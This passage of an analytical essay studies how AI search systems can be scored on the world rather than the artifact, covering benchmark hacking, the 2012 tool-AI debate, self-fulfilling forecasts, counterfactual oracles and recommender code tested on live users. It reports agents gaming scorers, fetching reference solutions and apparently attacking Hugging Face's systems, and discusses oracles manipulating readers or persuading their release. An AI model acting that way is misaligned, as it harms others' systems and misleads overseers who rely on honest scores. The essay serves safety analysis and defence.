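The audit included an older system, LLM-SR, that prompts the same language model for one candidate at a time, without tools. None of its 12,012 candidates accessed a file or tried to output hidden values. This is suggestive but weak evidence, since LLM-SR also differs from the agents in other ways and its records contain only part of each response.

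Sakana's search shows that a proposer without such tools can still find an exploit by chance. An agent can look for one deliberately and test it before submitting anything, and with internet access it can search beyond its own machine. *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, from the AI company Poolside, describes a model in training whose score on a programming benchmark jumped by 20% over a weekend. One of the tricks Poolside lists is fetching the reference solutions from the web.

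METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) concludes that when OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, their main aim seems to have been to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked. So a score on fixed tasks can create pressure to interfere with other people's computers if the proposer can reach them. Such a system is not tool-like, even if its scoring rule ignores how anyone responds.

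### Score, place and access

Artifact scope is therefore a property of the score, the place where candidates run and the proposer's access, taken together. Let $R$ be everything that can affect a candidate's score apart from the candidate itself and the fixed data. Let $W$ be everything that a running candidate or the proposer can change. The evaluator is artifact-scoped in practice only if $R$ is empty. If instead

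$$R \cap W \neq \varnothing,$$

the search may be able to raise its score by changing its surroundings.

In Layzell's laboratory, $R$ contained the PCs' radio signals but $W$ did not, so the score was unreliable without rewarding influence over the PCs. The buffer in the toy evaluator belongs to both sets because the candidate can both read and write to it.

These sets cover what the search can change but not what the proposer can read. A proposer can use a stolen answer key to raise the score without changing the scoring process, so an inspector has to check both.

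| Part | What to inspect |
|---|---|
| Score | Everything the scoring code reads, including clocks, instruments, files and shared memory. The order in which it runs the reference and the candidate. Whether the winner still wins on new inputs and on another machine. |
| Place | Which files, processes and networks a running candidate can read or change. Whether the operating system blocks everything else. Whether each candidate starts with clean memory. |
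| Access | The proposer's tools, passwords and network connections. Whether it can see the scoring code or hidden tests. What error messages reveal to it. Records of its failed attempts to reach further. |

As with the Go networks' inputs, an inspector can check much of this without reading the evaluator's rule. An enforced barrier is better evidence than a clean audit, since Peng and colleagues acknowledge that their audit could miss anything that left no trace in the records. They also say that enforcing limits on file access would require a proper sandbox. Even with a sandbox, someone has to repeat the inspection whenever the proposer gets a new tool.

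## Advice systems: the 2012 tool AI dispute and forecasts that change events

The 2012 dispute over "tool AI" was about systems that only give advice. A sandbox can keep a candidate away from the machine that scores it, but advice must reach people to be useful. Advice systems still look like natural tools, because a person decides whether to act on their recommendations.

### A planner like Google Maps

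In May 2012 Holden Karnofsky, co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, published *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, a critique of the organisation now called MIRI. Among other objections, he argued that it had neglected the difference between a "tool" and an "agent". His example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic and displays the best one. The driver can follow the route, ignore it or change the settings.

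According to Karnofsky, agents and tools both first calculate which action would maximise some quantity, given a fixed set of data. An agent then carries out the action, whereas a tool displays it with an explanation. The tool has no instruction to maximise anything when it displays the result, so he saw no reason to expect the display to be deceptive.

A year earlier, when Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) discussed the idea by email, Karnofsky had sketched the program in pseudocode for Jaan Tallinn, a programmer and co-founder of Skype. In Python it would look roughly like this:

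```
def advise(request, actions, data):
    utility = make_utility(request)
    best, best_score = None, float("-inf")
    for action in actions:
        outcome = predict(action, data)
        if utility(outcome) > best_score:
            best, best_score = action, utility(outcome)
    report(best)
```

The function `make_utility` turns the user's request into a scoring rule. For a driver in a hurry, the score might be the negative of the travel time in minutes. The program goes through a fixed list of actions, predicts the outcome of each from fixed data, and selects the action with the highest score. If it predicts 42 minutes by motorway, 35 by the ring road and 51 through the centre, the scores are −42, −35 and −51, and it reports the ring road. The user can then add a constraint, such as avoiding tolls, and run it again. An agent would differ only in the last line of the program, which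 would drive the car along the selected route instead of reporting it.

The scoring rule in this example is legible, but its scope depends on `predict`. A route planner that adds up recorded travel times does the same kind of calculation as Google's data-centre simulator, so its score is artifact-scoped. But Karnofsky had in mind a far more general planner that could, for example, tell a user how to become powerful. To score plans for gaining power, `predict` has to estimate how other people would respond to them. The evaluator is then world-scoped, and the highest-scoring plan may well involve deceiving or threatening people.

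Karnofsky accepted that such a planner would be "an enormously dangerous entity", because it would help its users get whatever they wanted, but he denied that it would be under any pressure to manipulate them.

### Whose reaction enters the score

Yudkowsky replied in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* that "just make suggestions" is an English phrase, not a specification. In mathematical terms, the planner is a program with a screen and a criterion to maximise. The criterion could cover "the monitor, the humans looking at the monitor, and the rest of the world", together or separately, and a designer must specify which.

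His best example, simplified from a reader's comment, is a patient who asks a planner for the cheapest way to get rid of his disease. The planner replies that he will soon die, that nothing can prevent it, and that this forecast is almost perfectly reliable. The patient believes this and kills himself, so the forecast comes true and the disease is gone at no cost.

Whether Karnofsky's program could do this depends on what its `predict` function predicts, which is ambiguous. A commenter on *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, a repost of the argument, noticed that the function might predict either what happens if people carry out an action or what happens if the program outputs that action.

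If `predict` assumes that the patient carries out the action, his reaction to the report never enters the score. A careless utility function could still rank his death first, since a dead patient has no disease and no treatment costs. But the program would openly advise him to die, and he would presumably ignore it. Such a ranking would be a fault in the rule, like the missing four-cycle check in the graph example.

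If `predict` starts from what appears on the screen, the program is choosing among messages. The grim forecast now scores well because the patient will believe it, so the program has a control incentive over his beliefs. Karnofsky's claim that there is no incentive to make the display deceptive therefore holds only for the first version of the program, even though the utility function is equally readable in both.

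The choice between the two versions is hard because users need explanations. Yudkowsky points out that if someone had asked the chess computer Deep Blue to justify a move, the full answer would have been a tree of billions of move sequences. A planner might recommend a DNA sequence whose protein cures cancer, and no human could check the claim unaided. If a designer tries to make the artifact more legible by having the utility function reward plans that the user understands, the score depends on what happens in the user's mind, which widens the evaluator's scope.

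In the comments, Karnofsky proposed a fixed procedure for displaying the plan that used no utility function. Yudkowsky doubted that a program could explain a superhuman plan without working out which statements people would misunderstand. A fixed display is enough for a route, but a plan with ten thousand steps needs a summary, and the program needs some way to select what to leave out. Designers could choose the summariser using a frozen log of past explanations and readers' test results, so that new readers' reactions would not affect the choice. The summariser might then do badly on plans unlike any in the log.

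Much of the dispute had little to do with the evaluator's scope. Tallinn objected that anyone could write a short "master" program that repeatedly asks the planner for the best action and carries it out. He also worried that the calculation itself might have side effects, such as taking over more computers, which depends on what the program can access while it runs. Yudkowsky added that most software already acts without asking, as when a car adjusts its fuel mix without consulting the driver. These are good reasons to doubt that people would keep a powerful planner in an advisory role, but they apply regardless of what the planner's evaluator scores.

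Tallinn doubted that the first AI of human-level generality would be a planner of this kind, have no harmful side effects, and not be used to create another kind of AI. He gave this combination less than a 10% chance on general grounds and probably less than 1% after weighing the evidence. Karnofsky thought the planner was the natural form for such an AI, since most software he knew worked that way.

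### Accuracy as a goal

Another participant in the debate defended tools on different grounds, arguing that a tool may rate its answers for relevance or accuracy but has no utility function over the world. But Tallinn had already worried in his emails that a question-answering system has an implicit goal of "maximizing the probability that the answer is true".

Which side is right depends on the question. An answer about how much rain fell last year can become more accurate only by matching the records more closely. A forecast of whether a bank will fail next week can also become more accurate because depositors read it and react, so a function that measures its accuracy is also a function over the world.

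Suppose a system announces a probability $p$ for an event, and let $y$ be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The forecast's Brier score is $(p-y)^2$, and lower is better. A forecast of 0.8 scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't.

If the event's true probability is $q$, the expected loss is

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q).$$

As long as $q$ is fixed, the forecaster can reduce only the first term, and the best forecast is $p=q$. A scoring rule is called proper if announcing the true probability is always at least as good as announcing anything else, and strictly proper if it is always better. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) notes that most work on such rules assumes that the forecast does not affect the event, and quotes a 1956 paper by McCarthy that states this assumption explicitly.

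Now suppose that a newspaper publishes a forecast of a petrol shortage. If it announces 0.30, most drivers carry on as usual, and a shortage follows with probability 0.30. If it announces 0.95, drivers rush to fill their tanks, and a shortage follows with probability 0.95. Each forecast is self-fulfilling, which means that once people have read it, the event has exactly the announced probability. The first term of the loss is then zero, and the expected loss is $p(1-p)$:

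- For 0.30, it is 0.30 × 0.70 = 0.21.
- For 0.95, it is 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475.

Both forecasts are honest, but a system that minimises expected loss will announce 0.95 and make a shortage more than three times as likely. The formula rewards certainty rather than shortages as such, and the forecaster can produce certainty by choosing which crowd reaction to set off. If the self-fulfilling forecasts were 0.30 and 0.02, the same system would announce 0.02 and keep everyone calm.

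Anyone who knows school algebra can fully understand the scoring rule $(p-y)^2$. Applied to a forecast of tomorrow's rain, it rewards only accuracy, because reading the forecast doesn't affect the weather. Applied to the petrol shortage, it also rewards steering the drivers, because they read the forecast and their response affects the score. The rule is equally legible in both cases, so the comparison isolates the effect of scope, although it is arithmetic and not an observation of a deployed system. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) still lists forecasts that change their own outcomes among the fundamental problems of AI oracles, systems that only answer questions.

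### Forecasts that score best by being wrong

*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) shows that the system generally would not be honest, in the sense of announcing a probability that turns out to be correct.

Let $f(p)$ be the event's probability after people have read the forecast $p$. The expected Brier loss is then

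$$\big(p-f(p)\big)^2 + f(p)\big(1-f(p)\big).$$

The first term penalises inaccuracy and the second penalises uncertainty. Slightly exaggerating a self-fulfilling forecast hardly changes the first term, because the square of a small error is tiny. It usually lowers the second term by more, because the exaggeration makes the event more certain, so the total penalty usually falls.

Oesterheld and colleagues give the example of a newspaper's AI that forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. Depositors react according to

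$$f(p) = p - \tfrac{3}{2}(p-0.1)(p-0.6)(p-0.9),$$

so the self-fulfilling forecasts are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. The table applies the Brier score to these and to two others.

| Announced probability | Actual probability of a run | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.082 | 0.078 |
| 0.10 | 0.100 | 0.090 |
| 0.60 | 0.600 | 0.240 |
| 0.90 | 0.900 | 0.090 |
| 1.00 | 0.946 | 0.054 |

The forecast with the lowest loss is 1.00. It overstates the danger and causes a run in nearly 95% of cases. A forecast of 0.10 would have been accurate and left the bank fairly safe.

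The problem can arise even when only one forecast is self-fulfilling. Suppose that forecast is 0.70, and each point added to the forecast raises the event's probability by half a point. Announcing 0.70 gives an expected loss of 0.21. Announcing 1.00 raises the probability to 0.85 and lowers the expected loss to 0.15, even though the forecast is wrong by 15 percentage points. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every strictly proper scoring rule has cases like this, in which the probability changes by less than the forecast does and the only self-fulfilling forecast isn't the best. Under fairly mild assumptions about how readers' reactions vary, a best forecast other than 0 or 1 is almost never self-fulfilling.

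They also simulated 948 random cases with five possible outcomes each. The best-scoring forecast was an average distance of 0.10 from the true probabilities. These are toy cases, and the forecaster knows exactly how readers will react. A real system would have to learn this, and might never do so if it were trained only on historical data.

Changing the scoring rule helps only a little. For events with two outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues construct scoring rules that make the best forecast arbitrarily close to a self-fulfilling one, but these rules must penalise errors enormously more at some probabilities than at others. No proper rule can achieve this with three or more outcomes. Even with two, the system would still have a reason to favour one self-fulfilling forecast over another. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) presents a simple class of rules that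 removes the reward for manipulation, but its model covers only yes-or-no events.

Changing the procedure works better than changing the formula. At each step, the designer can treat the probability that followed the last forecast as fixed and set the next forecast to match it. In the bank example, a forecast of 0.70 leads to a probability of 0.718, which becomes the next forecast, and the process continues until it reaches 0.90. A forecast of 0.50 leads to 0.476 and eventually to 0.10. The starting point determines which forecast the process reaches, and no step rewards changing what depositors do.

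The bank may still fail, because a forecast of 0.90 makes a run likely whether or not the forecast was selected for that effect. The incentive could also return through an outer layer of selection, as in experiments by Krueger and colleagues. If a newspaper ran many such forecasters on different topics and kept those with the lowest losses, it would favour those whose forecasts had settled near certainty.

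### Scoring only the answers that nobody reads

The philosopher Stuart Armstrong's counterfactual oracle directly blocks the path by which an answer affects events through its readers. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) assume the worst case, in which the system is arbitrarily intelligent and at least one possible answer would persuade people to release it from confinement.

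After the oracle writes its answer, a mechanism hides the answer from everyone with some small probability. Armstrong and O'Rourke call this an erasure. After an erasure, an automatic process waits for the event and scores the answer against it. If there is no erasure, the oracle receives a reward of zero and shuts down, and people read the answer only after that.

Let $F$ be the quantity in question, $o$ the answer and $S$ a proper scoring rule, this time with higher scores better. Let $I_E$ be 1 after an erasure $E$ and 0 otherwise. The reward is

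$$R = I_E\,S(F,o),$$

and the best answer is $o=\mathbb{E}(F\,|\,E)$, the expected value of $F$ given that nobody reads the answer. An answer that people read earns nothing, whatever they do next, and an answer that can earn something has no readers to influence. The score still depends on a real event, but the event is no longer a response to the answer. If the chance of a petrol shortage is 0.40 when the newspaper prints no forecast, the oracle will answer 0.40, although 0.30 and 0.95 are the self-fulfilling forecasts.

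Armstrong and O'Rourke also describe a low-bandwidth oracle, which must choose its answer from a short list. Each item is too short to contain a persuasive argument. But people read the answer before the system is scored, so it can still affect the score by changing what they do. For example, if the oracle names next week's best-performing stock, investors may buy it and raise its price. Yudkowsky's provability oracle avoids this problem because announcing that a theorem has a proof cannot affect whether one exists.

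The main drawback of the counterfactual design is that its forecasts are wrong when people read them. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to forecast the profits of 26 invented companies. In their setup, when the public sees a forecast, a company's profit becomes 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the forecast. For a company that would have earned 6, the network learns to forecast 6, and the actual profit is then 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8. A forecast of 10.5 would have been self-fulfilling. Training reduced the network's error to zero on the forecasts nobody saw, but not on the published ones.

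For warnings, this error can be an advantage. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask about future risks want self-defeating predictions. A town that asks how many houses the next flood will damage wants to know what happens if it does nothing. If the answer is 200 and the town builds a wall in response, the forecast turns out wrong because it helped prevent the damage. The same error hurts an investor who wants to know next year's actual profit.

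The other drawbacks are practical. The oracle learns only from answers that are erased before anyone sees them, so if one answer in a hundred is erased, a thousand training examples require about 100,000 questions. An automatic process must be able to measure the outcome, and the oracle must be unable to manipulate that process. If doctors ask whether a treatment works, they have to try it even when the answer is erased, because otherwise there is no outcome to score the answer against.

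People must also go without an erased answer. If they put the same question to a second oracle, the first may predict this and answer for a world in which people have read the second one's forecast. Its answer would then depend on the effects of a forecast, which the erasure was supposed to prevent. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* proposes a variant in which erasures happen only inside the system's model of the world. Users would then never lose an answer, but they would rely on the model to predict what would happen without it.

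## Recommender code changed by AI and tested on live users

Companies that run large video feeds now let language models rewrite the code that picks videos, show the results to real users, and keep the changes that raise measures such as time spent in the app. These are the clearest world-scoped searches now in use, and roughly the opposite of Armstrong's oracle, which earns a reward only when nobody reads its answer. Engineers at YouTube and at Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video app, have each published a detailed account of such a search.

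### Two agents and a journal at YouTube

*Self-Evolving Recommendation System* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a search over the code of a model that ranks videos on YouTube's watch page. The model, a neural network, learns from logs of what users did. Its training target is a reward, a formula that combines signals such as watch time into a single number.

A good formula is hard to find because YouTube wants long-term user satisfaction, and evidence of that takes days or weeks to arrive. The engineers therefore treat the problem as one optimisation inside another:

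$$\theta^*(\Phi) = \arg\min_\theta L(\theta,\Phi), \qquad \Phi^* = \arg\max_\Phi M(\theta^*(\Phi)).$$

Here $\Phi$ is everything an engineer might change, including the training algorithm, the network's structure and the reward formula. For a given $\Phi$, training finds the weights $\theta^*$ with the smallest error $L$ on the logs. $M$ stands for the company's main business metrics, which it can measure only by testing the trained model on live users.

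Two agents, both running on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, divide the work. The offline agent runs every five minutes to propose changes, train models and score them on logged data. The score is the training error unless a change alters the reward formula. The errors are then no longer comparable, because predicting clicks is easier than predicting clicks and satisfaction together, so the agent uses a substitute, such as how well the model's predictions match the videos that people watched for a long time. It also queries the logs for ideas, such as the hypothesis that videos people share also keep viewers watching longer.

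The online agent runs once a day. It ranks the candidates, trains the most promising, gives each a share of live traffic and collects the business metrics. It also stops testing candidates that have dropped out of the top group. Both agents read a shared journal that lists every configuration tried, its offline score and any live results.

The offline score is artifact-scoped, but users' responses still reach the offline search in two ways. The agent's prompt includes the live results of earlier candidates and an instruction to favour the kinds of change that did well. New jobs also use the latest day's log data, which includes how people behaved under changes that YouTube has already launched.

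Wang and colleagues report these gains from live tests, with intervals in brackets.

| Change | Metric for all of YouTube | Metric for the page tested |
|---|---|---|
| New training algorithm | +0.06% (0.03 to 0.09) | +0.12% (0.05 to 0.19) |
| New network structure | +0.06% (0.02 to 0.11) | +0.14% (0.08 to 0.21) |
| New reward formula | +0.05% (0.02 to 0.08) | +0.17% (0.13 to 0.22) |
| Reward settings tuned on live tests | +0.05% (0.01 to 0.08) | +0.21% (0.13 to 0.29) |

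These numbers are small but good for a mature product. On the first metric, the system's improvements beat an average of 64% of the launches engineers had produced by hand over six months, and on the second they beat 73%. The paper doesn't name either metric, so outsiders can't tell whether a rise means more viewing, more return visits or higher satisfaction in surveys.

The new reward formula multiplies the old one by a factor that reflects whether the user is actively engaging with content on the site. It fits on a line or two, so an engineer can easily read it and see what the ranking model will learn to predict. But the engineer can't tell from the formula why the business metrics rose. The videos may have suited people better, or people may have formed a habit.

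The last row of the table is the purest case because the agent adjusted four numbers in the reward formula using only live tests, with no offline score. In two weeks it found settings that raised both metrics, which engineers had failed to do in several months of trying. The score came entirely from users' responses, so any change in their habits that moved the metrics during a test counted towards it. A control incentive on those habits is therefore possible.

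The system runs on the order of 100 experiments a week, compared with one to ten for the manual workflow. Language-model fees came to about $20,000 over six months. People still give the offline agent its initial research idea and review the live metrics at the end. The online agent's instructions also include guardrails that limit how far certain other metrics may move.

### Kuaishou's 374 ideas

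Kuaishou's system, from June 2026, relies even more on live tests. In *AgentX* (Lao, Pan and colleagues, 2026), one agent proposes changes, a second writes the code, and a third runs the live tests and judges the results. Over three weeks, three copies of the system proposed 374 ideas for the app's main feed and its local-services business, and ten did well enough to qualify for release to all users. The eight for the main feed raised time spent in the app by a combined 0.561%, and the two for local services were worth more than 100 million yuan a year in revenue.

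Lao and colleagues call live results the "authoritative reward signal" because a change may improve an internal score and still harm users' long-term experience. They accept a change only if it raises its main metric by at least a set amount, the rise is statistically significant, and no guardrail metric worsens unacceptably.

At Kuaishou, severe deterioration in a guardrail metric blocks a change, but moderate deterioration sends it to a review, where it can still be approved if the gain is large enough. The stated reason is that the metrics are noisy, so vetoing every change with one bad reading would reject many good ones. That is fair, but it also means that a large enough increase in app time can outweigh some damage elsewhere. Google Cloud warns AlphaEvolve users about the same trade-off when a penalty is too small, though Kuaishou at least requires a review before accepting it.

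One change went through the loop twice. The first agent suggested promoting videos that people go on to share, save or replay. If $B$ is a video's existing score and $P$ measures this later behaviour, the new score was

$$B\,(1+\beta P),$$

with a fixed weight $\beta$. In the live test, watch time rose by 0.021%, but the number of active devices fell by 0.023%, and people aged 18 to 30 used the app slightly less. Several measures of variety also fell a little, including one of how many interests a user has. None of these movements was large enough to be sure of. The evaluation agent concluded that bait-like videos also get shared and replayed.

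The second version replaced $P$ with $\max(P-\tau,0)$, which treats any $P$ below a threshold $\tau$ as zero. If $B$ is 10, $\beta$ is 0.5 and $\tau$ is 0.4, the score of a mildly shareable video with $P=0.3$ falls from 11.5 under the first rule to 10 under the second, and the score of one with $P=0.8$ falls from 14 to 12. The agents also made the weight depend on how active the user is and switched to a base score aimed at watch time. Watch time then rose by 0.071%. Lao and colleagues report that the guardrails on user experience stayed stable, but they don't report the effect on variety for this version.

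Both formulas are simple enough to check by hand. The threshold probably removed some bait, and an engineer who read the first formula could have suggested the threshold. But the agents revised the formula because of what users did in the first test, and kept the revision because users watched more in the second.

People do more here than at YouTube. They approve ideas before coding starts, create each live experiment on the testing platform and authorise each wider release. Engineers working by hand still have better ideas on average. About 5.1% of theirs reach release, compared with 2.7% of the system's. The system makes up for this by running more experiments, about 12 at once per copy, compared with 1.5 per engineer.

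### How much of the selection came from users

Keeping 10 of 374 ideas amounts to $\log_2(374/10) \approx 5.2$ bits of selection per idea kept, about the same as picking one candidate out of 37. Lao and colleagues report a funnel that shows which stages contributed those bits.

| Stage | Ideas left | Selection |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed | 374 | |
| Passed automatic checks and human review | 106 | 1.8 bits |
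| Coded and launched as a live test | 100 | 0.1 bits |
| Won the live test | 10 | 3.3 bits |

Offline filters and reviewers therefore did about a third of the selecting, mostly for reasons that had little to do with an idea's merit. Of the rejected ideas, 64.7% failed because another experiment was already using the setting they needed, or because of a similar conflict. Only 1.2% failed because of a weak hypothesis or a risk to a guardrail. Most of the selection on merit happened in the live tests with users.

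This is weak selection by the standards of program search. FunSearch drew about a million samples for the cap set problem, and picking the best of a million takes about 20 bits of selection. Testing on real users is slow, and a platform has a limited number of them to divide among experiments.

Even 3.3 bits could matter, though. Suppose changes differ in how far they shift users' tastes, and these shifts have a correlation of 0.2 with the live score. If both follow a bell curve, the top tenth of changes by live score average about 1.75 standard deviations above the mean, so their effect on tastes averages 0.2 × 1.75 = 0.35 standard deviations above the mean. One such change would do little, but a platform that launches ten every three weeks could push tastes in the same direction for years. Nobody has published the correlation, and it could be zero or negative.

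Luck also affects which changes win. If none of the 100 tested changes had any effect, two or three would still show a significant gain at the usual 5% level, so the total of 0.561% is probably somewhat too high. *AutoLR* (Zhang, Chen and Xiao, 2026) describes a related problem in a system at the Chinese games company NetEase. When each accepted change becomes the baseline for the next, lucky measurements can add up to what looks like steady progress. Selecting changes by luck wastes effort, but it doesn't favour changes that influence people.

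### Revenue on a frozen log

A search for better code can aim to increase revenue without any customer responding to the code it produces. In *EvoRank*, Patel and Patel (2026) let a language model evolve code that ranks hotels, using records that Expedia released for a competition in 2013. The records cover about 399,000 hotel searches and show which hotels each person saw, clicked on and booked. The goals for the evolved code are relevance, bookings and revenue.

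The revenue score is higher when a ranking places the hotel that a guest booked near the top, and it scales with the price paid. Suppose a guest in the log booked a hotel for $150. Under the usual discount for position, the booking counts in full if the candidate ranks that hotel first, and for 63%, or about $95, if second. Putting a $400 hotel above it therefore lowers the score by about $55. The candidate gets no credit for guests who might have chosen the more expensive hotel, because the guest in the log has already booked.

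A live test could reverse the choice. Suppose every guest books the $150 hotel when it comes first. If the $400 hotel comes first, 20% of guests book it, 60% still book the $150 hotel and the rest leave. Average revenue rises from $150 to 0.2 × $400 + 0.6 × $150 = $170 per guest, so the live test favours tempting guests into the more expensive hotel. Both evaluators add up dollars and are equally easy to read, but only the live test rewards changing what people buy.

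Patel and Patel ran the search three times, with 50 rounds and about $10 of spending per run. On nearly 60,000 hotel searches the loop had never used, the best result scored 0.4352 for relevance, where 1 is perfect. A conventional model with carefully tuned settings scored 0.4296. The revenue gain was 0.0008, with an interval from −0.0034 to 0.0047, so it could easily be zero. The winning programs are readable and rely on sensible features, such as how a hotel's price compares with others in the same search.

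An earlier attempt evolved only the model's training objective. Scores rose steadily on the data used for selection, but on fresh data the best evolved objective beat its starting point by just 0.0002, and random search did at least as well. The loop had been selecting candidates that scored well by chance. This cost some money and could have misled a team that didn't check, but the search had no contact with customers and so could not influence them.

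An evaluator that measures revenue can therefore be artifact-scoped or world-scoped, depending on whether the money comes from a record or from people who have seen the candidate's ranking. Patel and Patel acknowledge that revenue on the log is only a proxy and that they didn't examine online effects. A hotel that people booked in 2013 partly because Expedia listed it first will look better in the log than it deserves.

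### Did either platform check for changed tastes?

Neither paper reports a test of whether users' preferences changed. YouTube's paper gives business metrics. Kuaishou's measures of variety come closest to such a test, but they may reflect what the feed showed people as much as what people wanted, so a fall in them is at most weak evidence that preferences changed.

A rise in viewing doesn't show whether the new code improved recommendations or changed users' habits, because either would produce it. A longer test doesn't show this either, because it gives changed tastes more time to affect the score, as in the earlier example of two ranking rules. Platforms do have a good reason to use delayed metrics such as retention, which they do partly to avoid rewarding clickbait. A better check would be to move both groups to the same version when the test ends. If the people who had the new version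 still watched more, or chose different videos, the change would have altered the users as well as their feed.

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, propose a way to look for such effects before launch. They train a neural network on past interactions to infer what users prefer and how those preferences move. They then simulate the same users under a new recommender and compare the result with a baseline that they regard as reasonably safe. One such baseline approximates how tastes would drift if the recommendations were random. The gap is

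$$D = \sum_t \mathbb{E}\big[x_t\cdot u_t - x_t\cdot u_t^{\text{safe}}\big],$$

where $x_t$ is the item the user picks at step $t$, $u_t$ is the user's preferences under the new recommender, and $u_t^{\text{safe}}$ is what they would have been under the baseline. Each product is the value of the item to a user with those preferences. If a video is worth 8 to the person the recommender has shaped and 5 to the person she would otherwise have been, it adds 3 to the gap.

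In tests on simulated users, a recommender trained for long-term engagement drew everyone's preferences towards one spot, and one that considered only immediate engagement did so less strongly. On a measure built from such comparisons, the long-term recommender scored 35% worse than the short-term one. The short-term one scored 40% worse than a third recommender, which was trained with a penalty for shifting preferences and still kept users engaged.

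The simulated users follow a model from earlier research in which tastes shift, so the experiment shows that the method can detect and reduce such shifts if they occur, but not that they occur at YouTube. Carroll and colleagues note that nobody at the time had measured how much manipulative influence of this kind occurs in practice. Their comparison is still relevant because YouTube's ranking model also learns to estimate the long-term value of what it shows.

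Their remedy is awkward for anyone who would make legibility the main test. Its evaluator is world-scoped and hard to read, because it relies on a neural network that predicts people, yet it is meant to penalise influence. A platform could run it alongside the click counts that it already understands. How well it protected people would depend on the network's accuracy and the choice of baseline. The penalty may also block some changes in taste that happen for good reasons.

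### What engagement ranking did on Twitter

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence from real users about what ranking by engagement selects. It reports an audit with preregistered hypotheses, for which the researchers recruited 806 Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten posts that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each participant, and the researchers also collected the ten most recent posts from accounts the participant followed. Participants then rated the posts in random order, without being told which list each came from.

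Twitter's algorithm chose more posts that were emotional, partisan or hostile towards the other political side. People said they felt worse about that side after reading them, and they didn't prefer the political posts that the algorithm picked. Twitter's own randomised experiments had found that its ranking made people spend more time on the site, so a live test that measured time would have favoured the ranking anyway.

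Readers reported more happiness, but also more anger, sadness and anxiety, from the algorithm's posts. Milli and colleagues had predicted more happiness but less of the other three emotions, because platforms test their algorithms for whether users come back. Testing for retention had evidently not removed the posts that upset people.

The study only partly supports the worry about engagement scores. It compared a whole ranking system with a simple list of recent posts, so it doesn't isolate the effect of live tests, and no AI agent was changing the code. It recorded people's reactions to about twenty posts in one sitting, not how their tastes changed over months. There is also evidence against the popular claim that YouTube's recommendations lead people step by step to extreme videos. Milli and colleagues cite later studies in which people often reached such channels through outside links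 and their own subscriptions.

As an alternative to ranking by engagement, the researchers built a third list from the posts that each person said they valued most. It contained less anger, partisanship and hostility, but may have included more posts that agreed with the reader's own views. A live search that used such ratings as its score would still be world-scoped. It could raise its score by influencing what people say they value, which may or may not be harder than influencing what they click on.

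No published evidence shows that either YouTube's agents or Kuaishou's harmed anyone. Direct evidence shows that engagement ranking can favour material people don't endorse, and simulations suggest that long-term optimisation can change people's tastes. Both systems select code changes based on user responses, which could reward these effects, and neither paper reports a test for them. The existing evidence is enough to justify such a test, but not to predict its result.

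### The case for live tests

A strong argument for live testing is that offline scores are often wrong. In a separate study, Lao and colleagues had their system combine ideas from published papers into new ranking models. It sent 22 of these to live tests after offline screening, and only five improved the live metrics. Releasing all 22 based on their offline results would have meant 17 changes with no demonstrated benefit, some perhaps harmful.

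Live tests can also reveal harms that nobody thought to include in an offline score. For example, use fell slightly among younger people under Kuaishou's first sharing formula, though the drop was too small to be certain. A long enough test could also catch the slow narrowing of users' interests that a frozen log misses, and checking for this in a small random group is safer than checking after a full release.

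Some live goals are also benign because they give the search no reason to influence users. The main goal of YouTube's agent was to make model training faster, which changing users' habits can't do. The agent made training eight times faster, through one fourfold speedup and one twofold speedup. Live tests served only to check that users were no worse off. The metric for all of YouTube moved by −0.01% in the first test (interval −0.05% to 0.03%) and by +0.01% in the second (−0.03% to 0.05%).

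A live test creates much less pressure towards influencing users when it checks a finished candidate than when it scores candidates during the search. *RecHarness* (Ling, Li and colleagues, 2026), written partly by engineers at Kuaishou, ran its search entirely on recorded data and put only the selected candidate in front of users. In a seven-day test on a short-video advertising platform, that candidate raised revenue by 0.534%. Testing one finished candidate can lead to its rejection, but it can't pick out the most influential of a hundred. In NetEase's system, engineers similarly choose which of the candidates that won offline go to live tests. The protection is partial, because a company that repeats this process for years and launches only what raises revenue is still, more slowly, selecting on users' responses.

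Using live tests only as a final check puts some improvements out of reach. YouTube's agent had no offline score for the four reward settings it tuned in two weeks, so a search with this restriction could not have found them in the same way. For changes like these, a platform must either give up the gain or let users' responses steer the search. If it lets users' responses steer the search, it should at least measure what happens to their tastes.

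## Text optimised for sales, votes and engagement

The live tests at YouTube and Kuaishou are slow because they need real users. Developers can avoid this delay by using a language model to simulate the users. They can have simulated readers choose between two drafts, train the writing model on the winning draft, and make it more persuasive within hours. The evaluator in this setup scores predicted responses, and no real person reacts to the text until training is over.

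### Twenty simulated customers

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) ran this kind of search in three settings. In the sales setting, a language model reads the description of an electronic product on Amazon and writes a one-paragraph pitch. In the election setting, it turns a US congressional candidate's biography into a short speech. In the social media setting, it turns a news article into a post meant to attract likes. Each setting has 1,024 items for training and another 1,024 for testing.

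El and Zou trained two small, openly available models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For each item, the model writes two versions. Twenty people simulated by OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini then read both, write down their thoughts and choose one. Each simulated person has a short biography, and the two that El and Zou print describe Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz* and a bitter actor from the film *Galaxy Quest*.

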